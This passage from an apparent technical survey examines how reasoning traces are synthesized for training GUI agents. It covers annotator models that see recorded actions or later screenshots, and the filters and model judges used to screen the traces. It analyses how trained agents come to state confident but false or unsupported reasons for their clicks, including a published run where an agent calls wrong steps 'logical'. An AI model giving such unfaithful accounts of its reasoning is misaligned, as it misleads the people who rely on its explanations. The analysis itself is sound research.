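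The teacher for these steps is QwQ-32B, a language model built for reasoning, and it does not see the recorded action. Liu and colleagues list its inputs as the goal, the available actions and a written description of the screen. The model produces reasoning and an action, and they reject the pairs whose action is wrong. The recorded action is therefore used only to grade the result, as in UI-TARS. The sub-goal helps select the steps, but the teacher does not receive it either.

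The teacher has other information that the student, the agent in training, lacks. Its description of the screen comes from the accessibility tree, which a second model compresses into a list of relevant elements with their coordinates. The student gets only the screenshot and the goal. For the 7-Zip step, QwQ-32B could read in the description that an entry called General Information sits at a certain position and quote that position in its reasoning. The student would learn to write the same sentence but would have to find the entry in the image. This is leakage, even though the label stays hidden. The compression could also leak the recorded action if the second model knew that action when it chose the relevant elements. Liu and colleagues do not specify how it chose them.

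*TongUI* (2025), which produced the GUI-Net-1M dataset, gives its annotator model more direct help. It uses web tutorials, which describe each step in words. A pretrained agent such as UI-TARS receives the description of the current step instead of the overall task, then writes a thought and an action. This worked better than giving it the overall task, which is consistent with the results of Yang and colleagues. In their tests, GPT-5, paired with a separate grounding model, matched 61.3 percent of actions when given the goal and 86.2 percent when given an instruction for the step. The finished dataset, however, pairs the thoughts with the overall task. The trained agent therefore has to work out each step from the goal, and the thoughts may contain no examples of this because the annotator model was given the step.

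### Letting the annotator model disagree

For GUI-Libra, Yang and colleagues show GPT-4.1 the recorded action as a "reference action", with a small red circle around the target. In the prompt, they ask the model to explain why it would take this action, if the action is reasonable, but let it choose a different one if it has sufficient grounds. They also tell it not to cite the reference action or the circle as a justification, since both are "outcomes of hindsight".

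Letting the model disagree with a label is useful when a fifth of the labels in a major source may be wrong. GPT-5 in VideoAgentTrek had to explain every action it received, whereas GPT-4.1 can disagree with a bad one. But GPT-4.1 still reads the label before it starts to reason, so the label can influence its reasoning even if an instruction keeps it out of the text. When the recorded action is one of several sensible choices, nothing prompts GPT-4.1 to consider the others.

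Overriding the label also creates a new kind of mismatch, because Yang and colleagues always take the coordinates from the original dataset. Suppose the recording has a click on a link below the search box, but GPT-4.1 selects the box instead. The thought and the action description then refer to the box, while the coordinates still point to the link. A later filter is meant to remove such steps. In those cases, the override mainly flags suspect labels and seldom produces a corrected example.

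### Matching the agent's own context

*UI-Mate*, a 2026 technical report from Tencent, describes an agent that learns mostly from tasks that agents carried out themselves, so there is no labelled action to show or hide. The agent reasons, acts and sees the result. The developers keep the run if a multimodal judge finds evidence on screen for everything the instruction asked for. Selecting runs by outcome accepts any valid route through a task, including one through the Help menu. It is also coarser than matching individual steps, since a successful run can include poor reasoning. Like thought bootstrapping, it loses hard material, but it loses whole tasks instead of single steps. *UI-Mate* acknowledges that such data lean towards tasks that current agents can already do.

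To fill the gap, the developers add recordings of people at work, which again need reasons. A teacher model writes these step by step, along with a description of each action. It has the same system prompt, interaction history and set of actions as the agent in use, and it receives older screenshots in the same form. This removes several sources of leakage found in other pipelines, because the teacher has no transcript, no accessibility tree and no earlier context that the agent would no longer have. The parameters of the human actions stay fixed, and checks reject traces that contradict the action or reveal information from the annotation.

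*UI-Mate* does not state whether the teacher is given the recorded action for the current step. The fixed parameters suggest that it is, because a teacher without them would often choose a different action and would rarely produce the exact coordinates of a human click. The check for leaked annotations also makes most sense if the teacher was given annotations. If the teacher is given the action, the method is action-shown synthesis with an otherwise realistic context, and Qin and colleagues' objection still applies.

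## How can the written reason differ from what determined the action?

A model that is shown the recorded action can write a thought to fit it, which is why Qin and colleagues hid the action. The harm depends on how the thought departs from the facts. A thought can be sensible advice but unrelated to the person's motive. It can also contain false statements about the screen, or true statements that the trained agent cannot check when it acts. The uncheckable statements are the hardest to notice because each one is true in its own example.

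### Motives that nobody wrote down

OpenCUA's recordings come from 634 part-time annotators. Wang and colleagues let them choose from about 200 applications and websites, gave them YouTube tutorials as a source of ideas, and asked for tasks of more than 15 steps. An annotator who reaches a setting through three nested menus may therefore be copying a tutorial or adding steps to a task that would otherwise be too short. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that annotators may not know the most effective method, such as a keyboard shortcut.

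Claude gets only the task and the click, so it explains the click by the task. It may then write in the trace that the three menus are the most direct route to the setting, although the person never looked for a shorter one.

This matters little for training if the menus do lead to the setting, since the agent can use a reason based on the task. But the trace is not evidence of why the person chose those menus.

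### Good reasons for mistaken clicks

One of OpenCUA's tasks is to insert a table with 5 rows and 2 columns in a slide called "Features". Suppose the person opens the Format menu, finds no table command, closes the menu and opens Insert. An annotator model explaining the click on Format might write that this menu contains the commands for adding objects to a slide. The sentence is fluent and matches the click, but it is false. An agent trained on it would learn to look for tables under Format.

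Wang and colleagues deliberately accept recordings with such mistakes because they think earlier datasets, which required every action to be correct, limit a model's ability to detect and recover from errors. If their reflector detects a wrong step, it describes the error, and the trace for the next step can mention it.

Some mistakes are hard to see in the before and after screenshots that the reflector compares. If a person opens the Format menu to look for the table command, the menu opens normally, and the click is a mistake only because the command is elsewhere. The reflector has to infer this from the open menu or from prior information about the application. Redundant actions can be even harder to spot. If a person saves a document twice, "I'll save again to make sure the changes are kept" is a plausible reason for the second save, but the person may have forgotten the first one.

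### Text and coordinates that disagree

A trace may refer to one element while the coordinates fall on another. Yang and colleagues attribute such mismatches partly to noisy recordings, where the coordinates can be wrong, and partly to the annotator model, which can misname the target or choose a different action.

A mismatch between the reasoning trace and the recorded click harms grounding, the agent's ability to match an element to its place on the screen. If the trace names the search box but the click's coordinates fall on a link below it, the agent learns to click the link when it has decided on the search box.

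Whether the trace or the label is wrong depends on what the person was trying to do. Suppose the person working in 7-Zip means to click General Information but accidentally clicks the entry below it. A trace that names General Information gives the person's real intention, but a check that compares text with coordinates would reject it because it contradicts the label. The same check would keep a trace that names the lower entry and gives an invented reason for choosing it, even though that trace misstates the intention.

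Trained agents have a similar problem. In their error study, Wang and colleagues give the example of making the 2 in "H2O" a subscript. The agent has to select only that character but often selects its neighbours too, so the plan can be right while the coordinates are off by a letter. They add that an agent may insert text one character away from the right place and still judge the action correct. The progress report in its next thought is then wrong.

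### Descriptions of things that are not there

An annotator model can fill gaps in what it sees with what such screens usually contain. If the label points to a toolbar icon that is too small to read, the model may guess that it is the Bold button because word processors usually have one there. Wang and colleagues wanted to minimise such hallucinations, and the red marker and enlarged patch should help with the element under the click, but not with the rest of the screen.

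Longer descriptions leave more room for error. Wang and colleagues suspect that irrelevant elements in their agent's screen descriptions mislead it. Giving the agent its full earlier thoughts as history, instead of the short action sentences, brought no benefit, and they warn that it may introduce hallucinations. An invented detail in one thought would become context for the next.

The next screenshot is another source of misplaced detail, since Lu and colleagues let GPT-5 mention an action's visible result. Suppose a presenter clicks the View tab of a spreadsheet program, and the toolbar changes to show Freeze Panes. If GPT-5 writes in the thought that Freeze Panes is visible, the agent will learn to write this while the command is still hidden. The transcript can have the same effect if the presenter tells viewers after the click where the command is.

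### One valid action presented as the only one

Wang and colleagues found that when their agent was given the task "Re-open the last closed browser tab", it pressed Ctrl+Shift+T in some runs and went through the history menu in others, which takes many more steps. A recording contains only one of these routes, and an annotator model that sees the label has to write a reason for that one.

Yang and colleagues' definition of partial verifiability makes the problem precise. Let $s$ be the state, which includes the task, the history and the screen. $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ is the set of actions that correctly advance the task from there, and $\tilde a(s)$ is the recorded action, which they assume belongs to the set. Comparing an action $a$ with the recording gives the reward

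$$\tilde r(s,a) = \mathbf{1}\{a = \tilde a(s)\},$$

which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reward is partially verifiable if

$$\tilde r(s,a) = 1 \Rightarrow a \in \mathcal{A}^*(s), \qquad \text{but} \qquad \tilde r(s,a) = 0 \not\Rightarrow a \notin \mathcal{A}^*(s).$$

An action that matches the recording is valid, but one that doesn't match may be valid too. Suppose a model chooses a shortcut with probability 0.6, the history menu with probability 0.3, and something useless with probability 0.1, and both the shortcut and the menu would work. If the recording contains the shortcut, the model appears to be right 60 percent of the time, although 90 percent of its choices would work. Yang and colleagues call the 0.3 probability of choosing the valid but unrecorded action the off-demo validity mass.

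They assume the recorded action is valid, but they found errors in AndroidControl's labels, so in practice a match isn't conclusive either.

The definition concerns rewards, but it also limits which reasons a recording can support. If the label is correct, the recording supports the claim that pressing Ctrl+Shift+T advances the task, but not that this is the best or only way, because it contains no information about the other members of $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$. Traces can still include the stronger claim, as Claude's reason for clicking the Google search box did.

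An annotator model could compare the recorded action with alternatives if it had a list of valid ones. Wang and colleagues compiled such lists by hand for AgentNetBench, their benchmark of 100 recorded tasks, so that an agent gets credit for any listed action. Compiling them for all 22,000 training tasks would take far more work.

### Choosing a screenshot that hides the cursor

Screenshots can also leak the target through the cursor's position and the highlight that many programs give the element under it. An agent could learn to click wherever the cursor is while writing a thought about the list of help topics. When the agent is in use, the cursor stays where the previous action left it, so the agent would tend to click there again.

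For every mouse click, Wang and colleagues use the last visually distinct frame from before the mouse started moving. *UI-Mate* instead repairs individual frames. If the cursor or a hover effect reveals the target, it replaces the frame with an earlier one from a buffer. If the interface is still loading, it uses a later frame. It returns to the source recording when necessary, checks the repaired frames again, and discards a trajectory only if the trajectory cannot be repaired or the annotation tool appears in the images.

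Using a frame from too early causes a different error. Some submenus open only while the mouse hovers over their parent entry. In a frame from before the mouse moved, the submenu is still closed, but the recorded click lands on an item inside it. Any trace that names this item refers to something missing from the agent's screen. OpenCUA's action set includes moving the mouse without clicking, which avoids the problem if the processed recording keeps the hover as a separate step.

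### When knowing the action is harmless

An annotator model with access to the next screenshot $s'$ samples a trace from $q(c \mid x, a, s')$, where $x$ is the context and $a$ the recorded action. With enough data and capacity, an agent that minimises the training loss from $x$ alone reproduces an average over everything the annotator model saw:

$$\pi(c \mid x) = \sum_{a,\,s'} p(a, s' \mid x)\; q(c \mid x, a, s').$$

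Here $p(a, s' \mid x)$ is the share of recordings in which action $a$ and screen $s'$ follow context $x$. The agent writes the trace before it sees the next screen, so it can't match the trace to that screen.

Showing the annotator model the action is harmless if the model draws from the true distribution of reasons. Let $r(c \mid x, a)$ be the share of people with reason $c$ among those who took action $a$ in context $x$. By the rules of probability,

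$$p(a \mid x)\; r(c \mid x, a) = r(c \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, c).$$

People form a reason and then act on it, while an annotation pipeline takes a recorded action and adds a reason. If the annotator model gives each reason as often as people had it for that action, both processes produce the same pairs of reason and action in the same proportions, and an agent trained on the pairs learns the same thing either way. Writing the reason after the action is therefore not a flaw in itself. However, annotator models may give reasons that people didn't have, or give them in the wrong proportions. Developers can't check this against their recordings, because the recordings contain no reasons.

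The agent's statements can be unreliable even with the true distribution. A person who used a program yesterday may open the Tools menu because they remember that the Export command is there. An exact transcript of this thought would contain information missing from $x$. The agent can responsibly state that Export is in the Tools menu only if $x$ supports it or if it learned enough about the program in training.

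### An illustration with three menus

Suppose the task is to export a file in a program whose window has three menus, Page, Tools and More. The program has several versions that look identical on this screen. Export is under Page in a third of them, Tools in another third and More in the rest. The people in the recordings know their own version and open the right menu at once.

An annotator model sees the click, and perhaps also the open menu, and writes "Export is under Tools, so I'll open Tools." Every such sentence in the dataset is true. The trained agent learns to name Tools, Page and More a third of the time each, because nothing on the screen shows which menu contains Export. It then opens the menu it named, so its click always matches its written reason, but that reason is false two times in three.

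The agent could instead have learned to write "Export could be under any of these menus. I'll try Tools and go back if it isn't there." This reasoning is true every time. The first click succeeds no more often than before, but the agent has a plan for when it fails, which is likely. It tries the menus one after another and opens two on average before it finds Export.

The confident sentence can arise even if the annotator model never sees the next screenshot. Suppose the people in the recordings are guessing too, and two thirds of their first clicks open the wrong menu. If the pipeline removes these clicks as mistakes, every remaining first click opens the right one. A trace that states where Export is will then be true throughout the training data, because the pipeline has removed the cases where it would have been false. OpenCUA's reflector could have this effect, although the later steps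 of such a recording would still show the agent how to recover.

How often the sentence is wrong depends on how much the versions vary. If Export is under menu $i$ with probability $p_i$, an agent that samples its sentence in proportion to the training data is right with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. An agent that always writes the most probable sentence is right with the largest of the $p_i$:

| Share of versions with Export under Tools, Page and More | Sentence true if the agent samples | Sentence true if it picks the likeliest |
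|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 44% | 60% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 66% | 80% |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the leaked information has become ordinary knowledge of the program. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) have this case in mind when they treat the next screenshot as an asset in *The Next Screenshot Knows*. In their example, an agent has to click Edit or View to reach a setting called Soft Wrap, and nothing on the screen shows which is right until the menu opens. Before the click, the agent has to draw its rationale $z$ from $p(z \mid s)$, where $s$ is the current screen, and several rationales are plausible. Someone who has also seen the next screen $s'$ can draw from $p(z \mid s, s')$, where the rationale is nearly determined.

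Li and colleagues argue that a rationale written with this knowledge contains a fact about the app that the action label leaves implicit, and that a model can learn the fact and use it next time. Their training method, Gated Hindsight Distillation, uses the next screenshot only where the agent fails to produce the recorded action without it but succeeds with it. The argument is sound for facts that stay the same between training and use. Without the next screenshot or some other source, an agent could learn where Soft Wrap is only by trying.

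Many such facts change. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors*, compared the steps for 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular apps. Only 44 percent of the tasks kept exactly the same steps after an update. Changes to the others included added or removed steps, a new starting point, and renamed controls. A trace such as "Export is under Tools" may be true when the developers train the agent and false after the next release, and nothing in its wording shows that this could happen.

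### Confident reasons in a real run

Wang and colleagues published a run in which an OpenCUA agent has to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. By step 4, the agent is on the browser's extensions page and needs to switch on Developer mode. In its thought, it lists several options but not this switch. It treats "Chrome" and "Chrome Web Store" as separate links, although they are probably the same one, and picks the Chrome Web Store link as the most logical next action.

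In the store, the agent writes that signing in is "a necessary step" for installing an extension from a local folder, and it clicks Sign In. Two steps later, it writes that signing in wasn't necessary. It eventually returns to the extensions page, and at step 10 it first mentions the Developer mode switch in its written reasoning.

The agent calls its choice logical in 12 of the first 13 steps, including both wrong clicks, so the word doesn't help a reader tell good steps from bad ones. Training data in which nearly every explained click is correct would encourage this tone, because confidence is rarely misplaced there. But a single run can't establish the cause, and the base model may have written this way before the training.

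### Teacher-forced rationalization

Most developers describe their traces as reasoning, but Han and colleagues are more direct and call their method teacher-forced rationalization. They train phone agents that receive a task and a hint, which is a written description of a path through the app. The hint may be outdated or belong to another task, so the agent first has to decide whether to follow it, use part of it or ignore it.

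Each training example starts from a correct path, whose description is altered in a known way to make a hint. The alteration may reword the description, delete steps, insert irrelevant ones, replace the later part with a different route, or substitute a path to another goal. The type of alteration determines the correct verdict, such as "follow" for a reworded description or "ignore" for a path to another goal. The teacher, a strong multimodal model, then receives the screen, the history, the task, the hint, the correct verdict and the recorded action, and writes a thought that justifies the verdict and the action.

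Han and colleagues defend this on the ground that the known alteration, not the teacher, determines the verdict, and that their program rebuilds both the action sentence and the executable command from the recorded trajectory. If the teacher misreads the screen or describes a button that isn't there, the error can't change where the agent learns to tap.

This defence works for the actions if the recording is right, but not for the thought, which the agent also learns to reproduce before the action. Han and colleagues concede that the teacher's annotations may introduce biases or errors.

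The verdict can leak information in the same way as the menu sentence. Suppose the hint is correct for two steps and then leads to the wrong part of the app. At the first step, the agent sees only the opening screen. Sometimes the wording of the task reveals that the later steps don't fit, but sometimes nothing does. In either case, the teacher already has the verdict "use part of it" and must write a justification for it.

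Han and colleagues also tested four trained models on real differences between app versions, with verdicts labelled by hand. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's verdicts of one type that are right with the share of cases of that type it finds. The average F1 was 91 percent for "follow", 64 percent for "ignore" and 59 percent for "use part of it". The score for partial use could be low because the evidence is often missing from the screen, though these cases may also be harder to judge when the evidence is there.

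For some of this data, the reason given in the thought can't have caused the action. Of the 4,340 decisions in the three training sets, 1,789 come from an automatic explorer that tapped through apps, choosing controls by the type of screen region they were in and by what it had already tried. A multimodal model later made up tasks from the resulting paths. The explorer had no such task when it tapped, so a thought that explains the tap by the task gives a reason that played no part in the choice. The thought may still be good advice for an agent that does have the task.

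## Which checks catch bad reasoning before training?

Before training, developers search their data for faults that leave evidence, such as a click that lands outside the button named in the text. Most of their checks compare two things that ought to agree, so what a check can catch depends on which two it compares. Han and colleagues, for example, explain their explorer's taps by tasks that a model made up later. The thought and the tap can agree perfectly even though the task didn't exist when the tap was made, and nobody could find that fault by reading the finished example.

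### Matching actions by rule

The check that takes the least compute is a program that compares a recorded action with one proposed by a model or written in a trace. It compares the action types first, then the arguments. For AgentNetBench, Wang and colleagues count a click as correct if it falls inside a box around the target, and a key combination as correct if it matches the listed one exactly. They score typed text by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. A scroll must have the right direction and location.

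How strict such a rule is depends on its thresholds. Yang and colleagues use a fairly loose threshold for typed text when they compute rewards in reinforcement learning. A text passes if its F1 score for shared words is above 0.5. "Meeting at 5 pm" shares three of its four words with "Meeting at 3 pm" and scores 0.75, so it would pass despite having the wrong time.

*UI-Mate* applies fixed rules to the action parameters in human recordings, and later rejects any trace that contradicts its action.

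A match between the model's action and the recorded action is informative only if the model chose its action without seeing the recorded one, as in action-withheld synthesis. In action-shown synthesis, the model can copy the recorded action, and a match then shows little more than that it copied correctly. The program that compares the actions doesn't examine the model's reasons in either case.

### Comparing screenshots before and after the action

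OpenCUA's reflector, which runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also uses evidence of what the action did. *CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reprints its prompt. Claude receives the task, the earlier steps, the thought, the action sentence, the code, and screenshots from before and after the action. It judges whether the step was correct and whether it was redundant, and writes a reflection.

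Wang and colleagues exclude redundant and incorrect steps from training. A step is redundant if it is unnecessary or unrelated to the task, such as a pointless scroll. It is incorrect if the code did not produce the expected change, if the action sentence and the code don't match, if the window was still loading, or if the thought or action contains a mistake.

This check should catch many clicks that miss their target. If the trace describes a click on General Information but a different help page opens, the second screenshot will show the mismatch. The check is less likely to catch a click that works as intended but doesn't help with the task, such as the mistaken click on the Format menu, because the menu opens as predicted in the trace.

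The trace helps define which change counts as expected. The same model also writes and judges the trace, so an error about the program can affect both the writing and the judging.

Wang and colleagues have evidence that their fuller traces help. An agent trained on them completed 15.3 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real desktop software, while one trained on shorter traces in the style of AGUVIS completed 11.5 percent. But the fuller traces also contain more planning and more memory of earlier steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much excluding faulty steps contributed.

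Other pipelines use the same pair of screenshots for narrower checks. In *ANCHOR* (2026), several tasks can share opening steps, but each task needs its own reasons for them. A model proposes several action-reason pairs, then judges whether each action is consistent with the change on the screen. This check doesn't test the reason, which enters the data along with the action.

*Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) uses a model to judge from the two screenshots whether a step turned out as expected, and passes the verdict to the model that writes the thought for that step. This check can cause leakage, because the trained agent must write its thought before it knows the outcome.

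### How often such judges are wrong

Lin and colleagues tested judges of this kind on 346 steps from agents' runs on OSWorld. Human annotators marked 182 as good and 164 as bad. They favoured good steps that were not obvious and bad steps that looked reasonable, which makes the test harder than a random sample would be.

GLM-4.5V-106B, an open vision-language model, did best with the reflector's prompt, judging 67.9 percent of the steps correctly. It was much better at recognising good steps than bad ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this leniency to the prompt including the run only up to the current step. A bad action can look reasonable at that point and prove harmful later.

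They also tried a prompt that covers the whole run, and a unanimous vote among three judgements. Two of the three came from GLM-4.5V-106B, one with each prompt, and the third from Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the whole run. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| Method | Bad steps accepted, of 164 | Good steps rejected, of 182 | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V-106B, reflector's prompt | 91 | 20 | 0 |
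| GLM-4.5V-106B, whole run | 53 | 62 | 0 |
| Three judgements, unanimous | 20 | 7 | 190 |

Showing the judge the whole run made it stricter but did not improve its overall accuracy, which was 66.9 percent. Requiring a unanimous vote gives much more reliable verdicts but leaves more than half of the steps undecided.

The effect on a dataset also depends on how common bad steps are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are bad and the judges make errors at the rates above. Filtering with the reflector's prompt would remove about 44 of the bad steps and 99 of the good ones, which lowers the share of bad steps from 10 percent to 6.5 percent. Keeping only the steps that pass all three judgements would lower it to 2.7 percent, but would discard more than half of the good steps.

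These figures don't measure OpenCUA's own reflector. Lin and colleagues did not test Claude, and they removed the thought and the action sentence from the prompt. Their judges had only the code and the screenshots, so the results show how well a model judges actions, not reasoning. Restoring the thought could help a judge notice a mismatch between the text and the click. It could also make a bad click look sensible, since the annotator model wrote the thought to justify that click.

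Lin and colleagues also sorted 53 mistakes that GLM-4.5V-106B made when it judged whether whole runs had succeeded. Faulty reasoning accounted for 36 percent and misread screenshots for 30 percent. In one case, an agent applied strikethrough to a line but missed the last few characters, and the judge accepted the result. Another 15 percent came from not knowing the software, as when an agent magnified the whole screen instead of enlarging the text. An annotator model with the same gap could write a convincing reason for the wrong setting.

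### Ten attempts at the same step

After GPT-4.1 writes the traces for GUI-Libra, Yang and colleagues apply two filters to their 170,000 steps. One tests whether another model would choose the recorded action. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, receives the context that the trained agent would have and predicts the action ten times, with some randomness each time. A prediction matches if it has the recorded action type and, for clicks, a nearby position. Yang and colleagues discard steps with fewer than three matches.

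The current step's trace plays no part in this test. If Qwen3-VL-8B matches the label with probability $p$ in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the step survives with probability

$$P(\text{kept}) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{10}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{10-j}.$$

The sum covers the cases with zero, one or two matches:

| Chance that one attempt matches | Chance that the step survives |
|---|---|
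| 0.05 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% |

A wrong label usually has a low $p$. If the recorded coordinates lie on an empty part of the screen, the model will rarely click there and the filter will almost certainly remove the step. But a correct label can also have a low $p$ if the decision is hard or the person chose an unusual method. If the person opened the Help menu but Qwen3-VL-8B presses F1 nine times out of ten, the filter will probably remove the step, although the menu works equally well.

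Qwen3-VL-8B's benchmark results suggest roughly how many correct steps the filter removes. Given the overall goal, the model matched the label at least once in four attempts on 66.1 percent of the AndroidControl steps whose labels Yang and colleagues had corrected, and on 52.8 percent of the steps in their corrected web benchmark. Steps that it fails to match in four attempts seldom reach three matches in ten. If the training steps are about as hard and the matching rules are similar, the filter would discard roughly a third of the phone steps and nearly half of the web steps even if every label were right. Since only about a fifth of AndroidControl's original labels are wrong, the filter may well remove more hard but correctly labelled steps than wrongly labelled ones.

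The filter can also favour leaked examples. If the screenshot shows the cursor already on the target, Qwen3-VL-8B can use it as a clue, which raises the agreement and makes the flawed step more likely to pass.

Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents*, make the opposite choice and keep the examples that a model gets wrong. Each example is a single grounding task, in which a model has to find the element that an instruction describes. Qwen2.5-VL-3B attempts each task once, and the researchers discard the tasks it solves because it has little to learn from them.

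The remaining examples mix hard tasks with wrong labels. To separate them, a second copy of the model is trained to decide whether an instruction and a box belong together. Its positive examples come from tasks that the base model solved. Its negative examples replace the correct box with that of another element in the same screenshot, which is harder to reject than a random patch of the screen.

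After this check, they select a varied subset, have GPT-4o mini remove ambiguous instructions, and verify the results by hand. This leaves 12,000 of 4.8 million examples, though part of the reduction comes from randomly sampling one large source.

They examine an example more closely when a model fails on it, whereas Yang and colleagues discard examples after repeated failures. Closer examination is easier for grounding than for whole tasks, because an instruction that names an element has one right answer, while a task can have several valid next steps. The filters apply only to the instructions and boxes, not to the reasoning traces, which GPT-4o mini writes for the finished set with the correct region highlighted.

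### Does the click land on the named element?

The other GUI-Libra filter checks whether the recorded click matches a written description of its target. Along with each trace, GPT-4.1 writes a short description of the target, such as "the search box at the top of the page". Qwen3-VL-32B then uses the description to find the element in the screenshot and draws a box around it. Yang and colleagues keep the step only if the recorded click falls inside the box.

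This check should remove steps in which GPT-4.1 chose a different element from the recorded one, because the coordinates still point to the original target. It should also remove steps in which GPT-4.1 misnamed the element or the coordinates were wrong.

Most key presses and scrolls have no target for the check to locate. Even for clicks, it tests only the short description in the action part of the output, not the roughly 210 tokens of reasoning before it. GPT-4.1 also sees a red circle around the target while it writes. If the person clicked the wrong link, GPT-4.1 can name that link and invent a purpose for it. Qwen3-VL-32B will then find the link, and the step will pass.

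Together, the two filters reduce the 170,000 steps to 81,000, and the number of trajectories falls from 19,000 to 9,000. Yang and colleagues don't report how many steps each filter removes. Unless some further selection took place, the losses must be concentrated in certain trajectories. A typical trajectory has nine steps, so if each step had an independent chance of about one half of being dropped, nearly every trajectory would keep at least one.

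To test the filtering, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model separately on the filtered and unfiltered data. On AndroidControl tasks that gave the model only the overall goal, filtering raised the share of steps matched in one attempt by 4.5 percentage points, and in at least one of four attempts by 6.3 points. The benchmark has 398 steps, so 4.5 points is about 18 steps. The result suggests that a smaller, cleaner dataset can be better than a larger one, at least for choosing actions. Because the experiment applied both filters, it doesn't show which one helped.

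It also may not carry over to larger models. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model matched 36.4 percent of the benchmark steps, against 54.8 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, so it still had to learn many steps that Qwen3-VL-8B could already handle. Yang and colleagues also train Qwen3-VL-8B on the filtered data. The filter removes the steps that Qwen3-VL-8B most often gets wrong, so losing them could do more harm to that model.

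### Checking the statements in a trace

None of these filters tests each statement in a trace, but a check that Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed in *CoT-Factory* does. Their agents work in a terminal, where they type commands and read text. As with GUI recordings, the actions exist and the missing reasoning has to be synthesized.

They first consider a simpler test, which measures how predictable a trace makes the recorded action. For history $h$, trace $r$ and an action $a$ made up of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$, a scoring model computes

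$$\ell(a \mid h, r) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(a_j \mid h, r, a_{<j}),$$

where $a_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before $a_j$. A low value means that the model expects the action after reading the trace. But Zhu and colleagues show examples in which a trace with arithmetic errors or a misreading of the situation scores better than the original, correct reasoning. A trace that ends "so I'll click General Information" makes the click easy to predict, however bad the sentences before it are.

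Asking a language model to judge the whole trace didn't work well either, because the judge sometimes accepted a trace and sometimes reported hallucinations in the same text. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the task. One component checks whether the trace can reasonably lead to the recorded action. Another splits the trace into problems and plans, each with the analysis that supports it, and a verifier checks every part against the history. They accept the trace only if it fits the action and every part passes. Longer traces are therefore more likely to be rejected. If each part passes with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all the parts of a ten-part trace pass about 60 percent of the time.

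Zhu and colleagues allow up to eight attempts at the reasoning for each step. If none passes, they keep the action and what followed it as context but don't train the agent to reproduce the unverified reasoning. This preserves more of the recording than discarding the step would.

Their verifier cannot see what happened after the action, and it checks whether a plan presents an expected outcome as something already observed. Both features help against leakage. Take the trace "Export is under Tools, so I'll open Tools", written when nothing on the screen shows where Export is. OpenCUA's reflector has the next screenshot, which shows Export in the open Tools menu, so the sentence looks true. A verifier limited to the history would find no support for the sentence and should reject it, unless the verifier accepts general knowledge of the program as support.

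It is unclear how well this would work on screenshots. A language model can compare a terminal's text output with a statement word by word, but a GUI verifier would have to recognise small icons and greyed-out buttons. Misreading screenshots was a common source of error for the judges that Lin and colleagues tested.

*AutoGUIWorld* (2026), which uses an image generator to produce screens for GUI agents, comes closer to such a check. For each step, a model checks whether a red box is on the intended element, whether the action is possible on that screen, and whether the reasoning agrees with the screenshot. In the overall grade, a missing target, a misplaced box or an impossible action is a major fault. Any other failure, including reasoning that contradicts the screen, is minor, although the filter also uses the separate verdict on each check.

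### What people have checked

Human audits in these projects mostly covered tasks and actions. Wang and colleagues had every recorded task graded by hand as rejected, ok, good or excellent for the clarity of its goal, its diversity and its complexity. They also checked 200 of the subject labels GPT-4o gave to tasks and found more than 96 percent correct. The 500-step review by Lu and colleagues covered actions inferred from videos, and Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit verified grounding examples. None of these audits gives an error rate for the reasoning.

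Such an audit wouldn't have to be large. If 20 percent of a dataset's traces contained a false statement about the screen, a random sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within four percentage points of that figure. Reviewers could also focus on disputed cases. In the benchmark described in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), several language models judge each run, and people decide the cases where their verdicts differ.

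However, human reviewers would share one of the models' limits. They could confirm that the help window contains an entry called General Information, but not that the person in the recording read it before clicking.

### Why a fluent rationalisation can pass

The table below shows which faults in a trace each check should catch. The entries are based on what each check compares, because nobody has measured detection rates for all of these faults. "Statement checks" means the method of Zhu and colleagues, applied to screenshots.

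| Fault | Rule matching | OpenCUA's reflector | Ten predictions | Box check | Statement checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace states a different action type or typed text | Yes | Usually | No | No | Usually |
| Text names a different element from the one clicked | No | Often | No | Usually | Often |
| Wrong click with a reason that fits it | No | If the next screen shows the error | Usually | No | If the history contradicts the reason |
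| Invented detail elsewhere on the screen | No | Sometimes | No | No | Often |
| Fact known only from the next screen | No | Rarely | No | No | Often |
| One valid action presented as the best or only one | No | Rarely | No | No | Sometimes |
| Cursor already on the target | No | No | No, and it raises agreement | No | No |
| Plausible reason that did not determine the action | No | No | No | No | No |

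Better models could improve most rows of the table, but not the last. Suppose two people carry out step 2 of the 7-Zip task. One reads the list of topics and clicks General Information, while the other clicks the same spot out of habit. Both recordings contain the same screenshots and click, so the annotator model may write the same trace for each.

A check uses the context $x$, the trace $c$, the action $a$ and perhaps the next screen $s'$. These inputs don't include what determined the action. If the two examples have the same $x$, $c$, $a$ and $s'$, the check has no basis for telling them apart, even though the trace is right about one person and wrong about the other. Adding checks that use the same inputs doesn't help.

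A fluent rationalisation is also well suited to passing these checks, because the annotator model writes from much the same evidence that the checks use. It names the marked element and describes the visible screen, and in some pipelines its input also includes the change that followed the action.

Some checks may favour unwarranted confidence. "Export could be under any of these menus, so I'll try Tools" is more honest than "Export is under Tools". But it mentions other menus that the agent might open, so a scoring model may then assign a lower probability to the recorded click. Developers who keep the trace that makes the click most predictable may therefore discard the more honest one.

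## Does training on synthetic reasoning make agents better?

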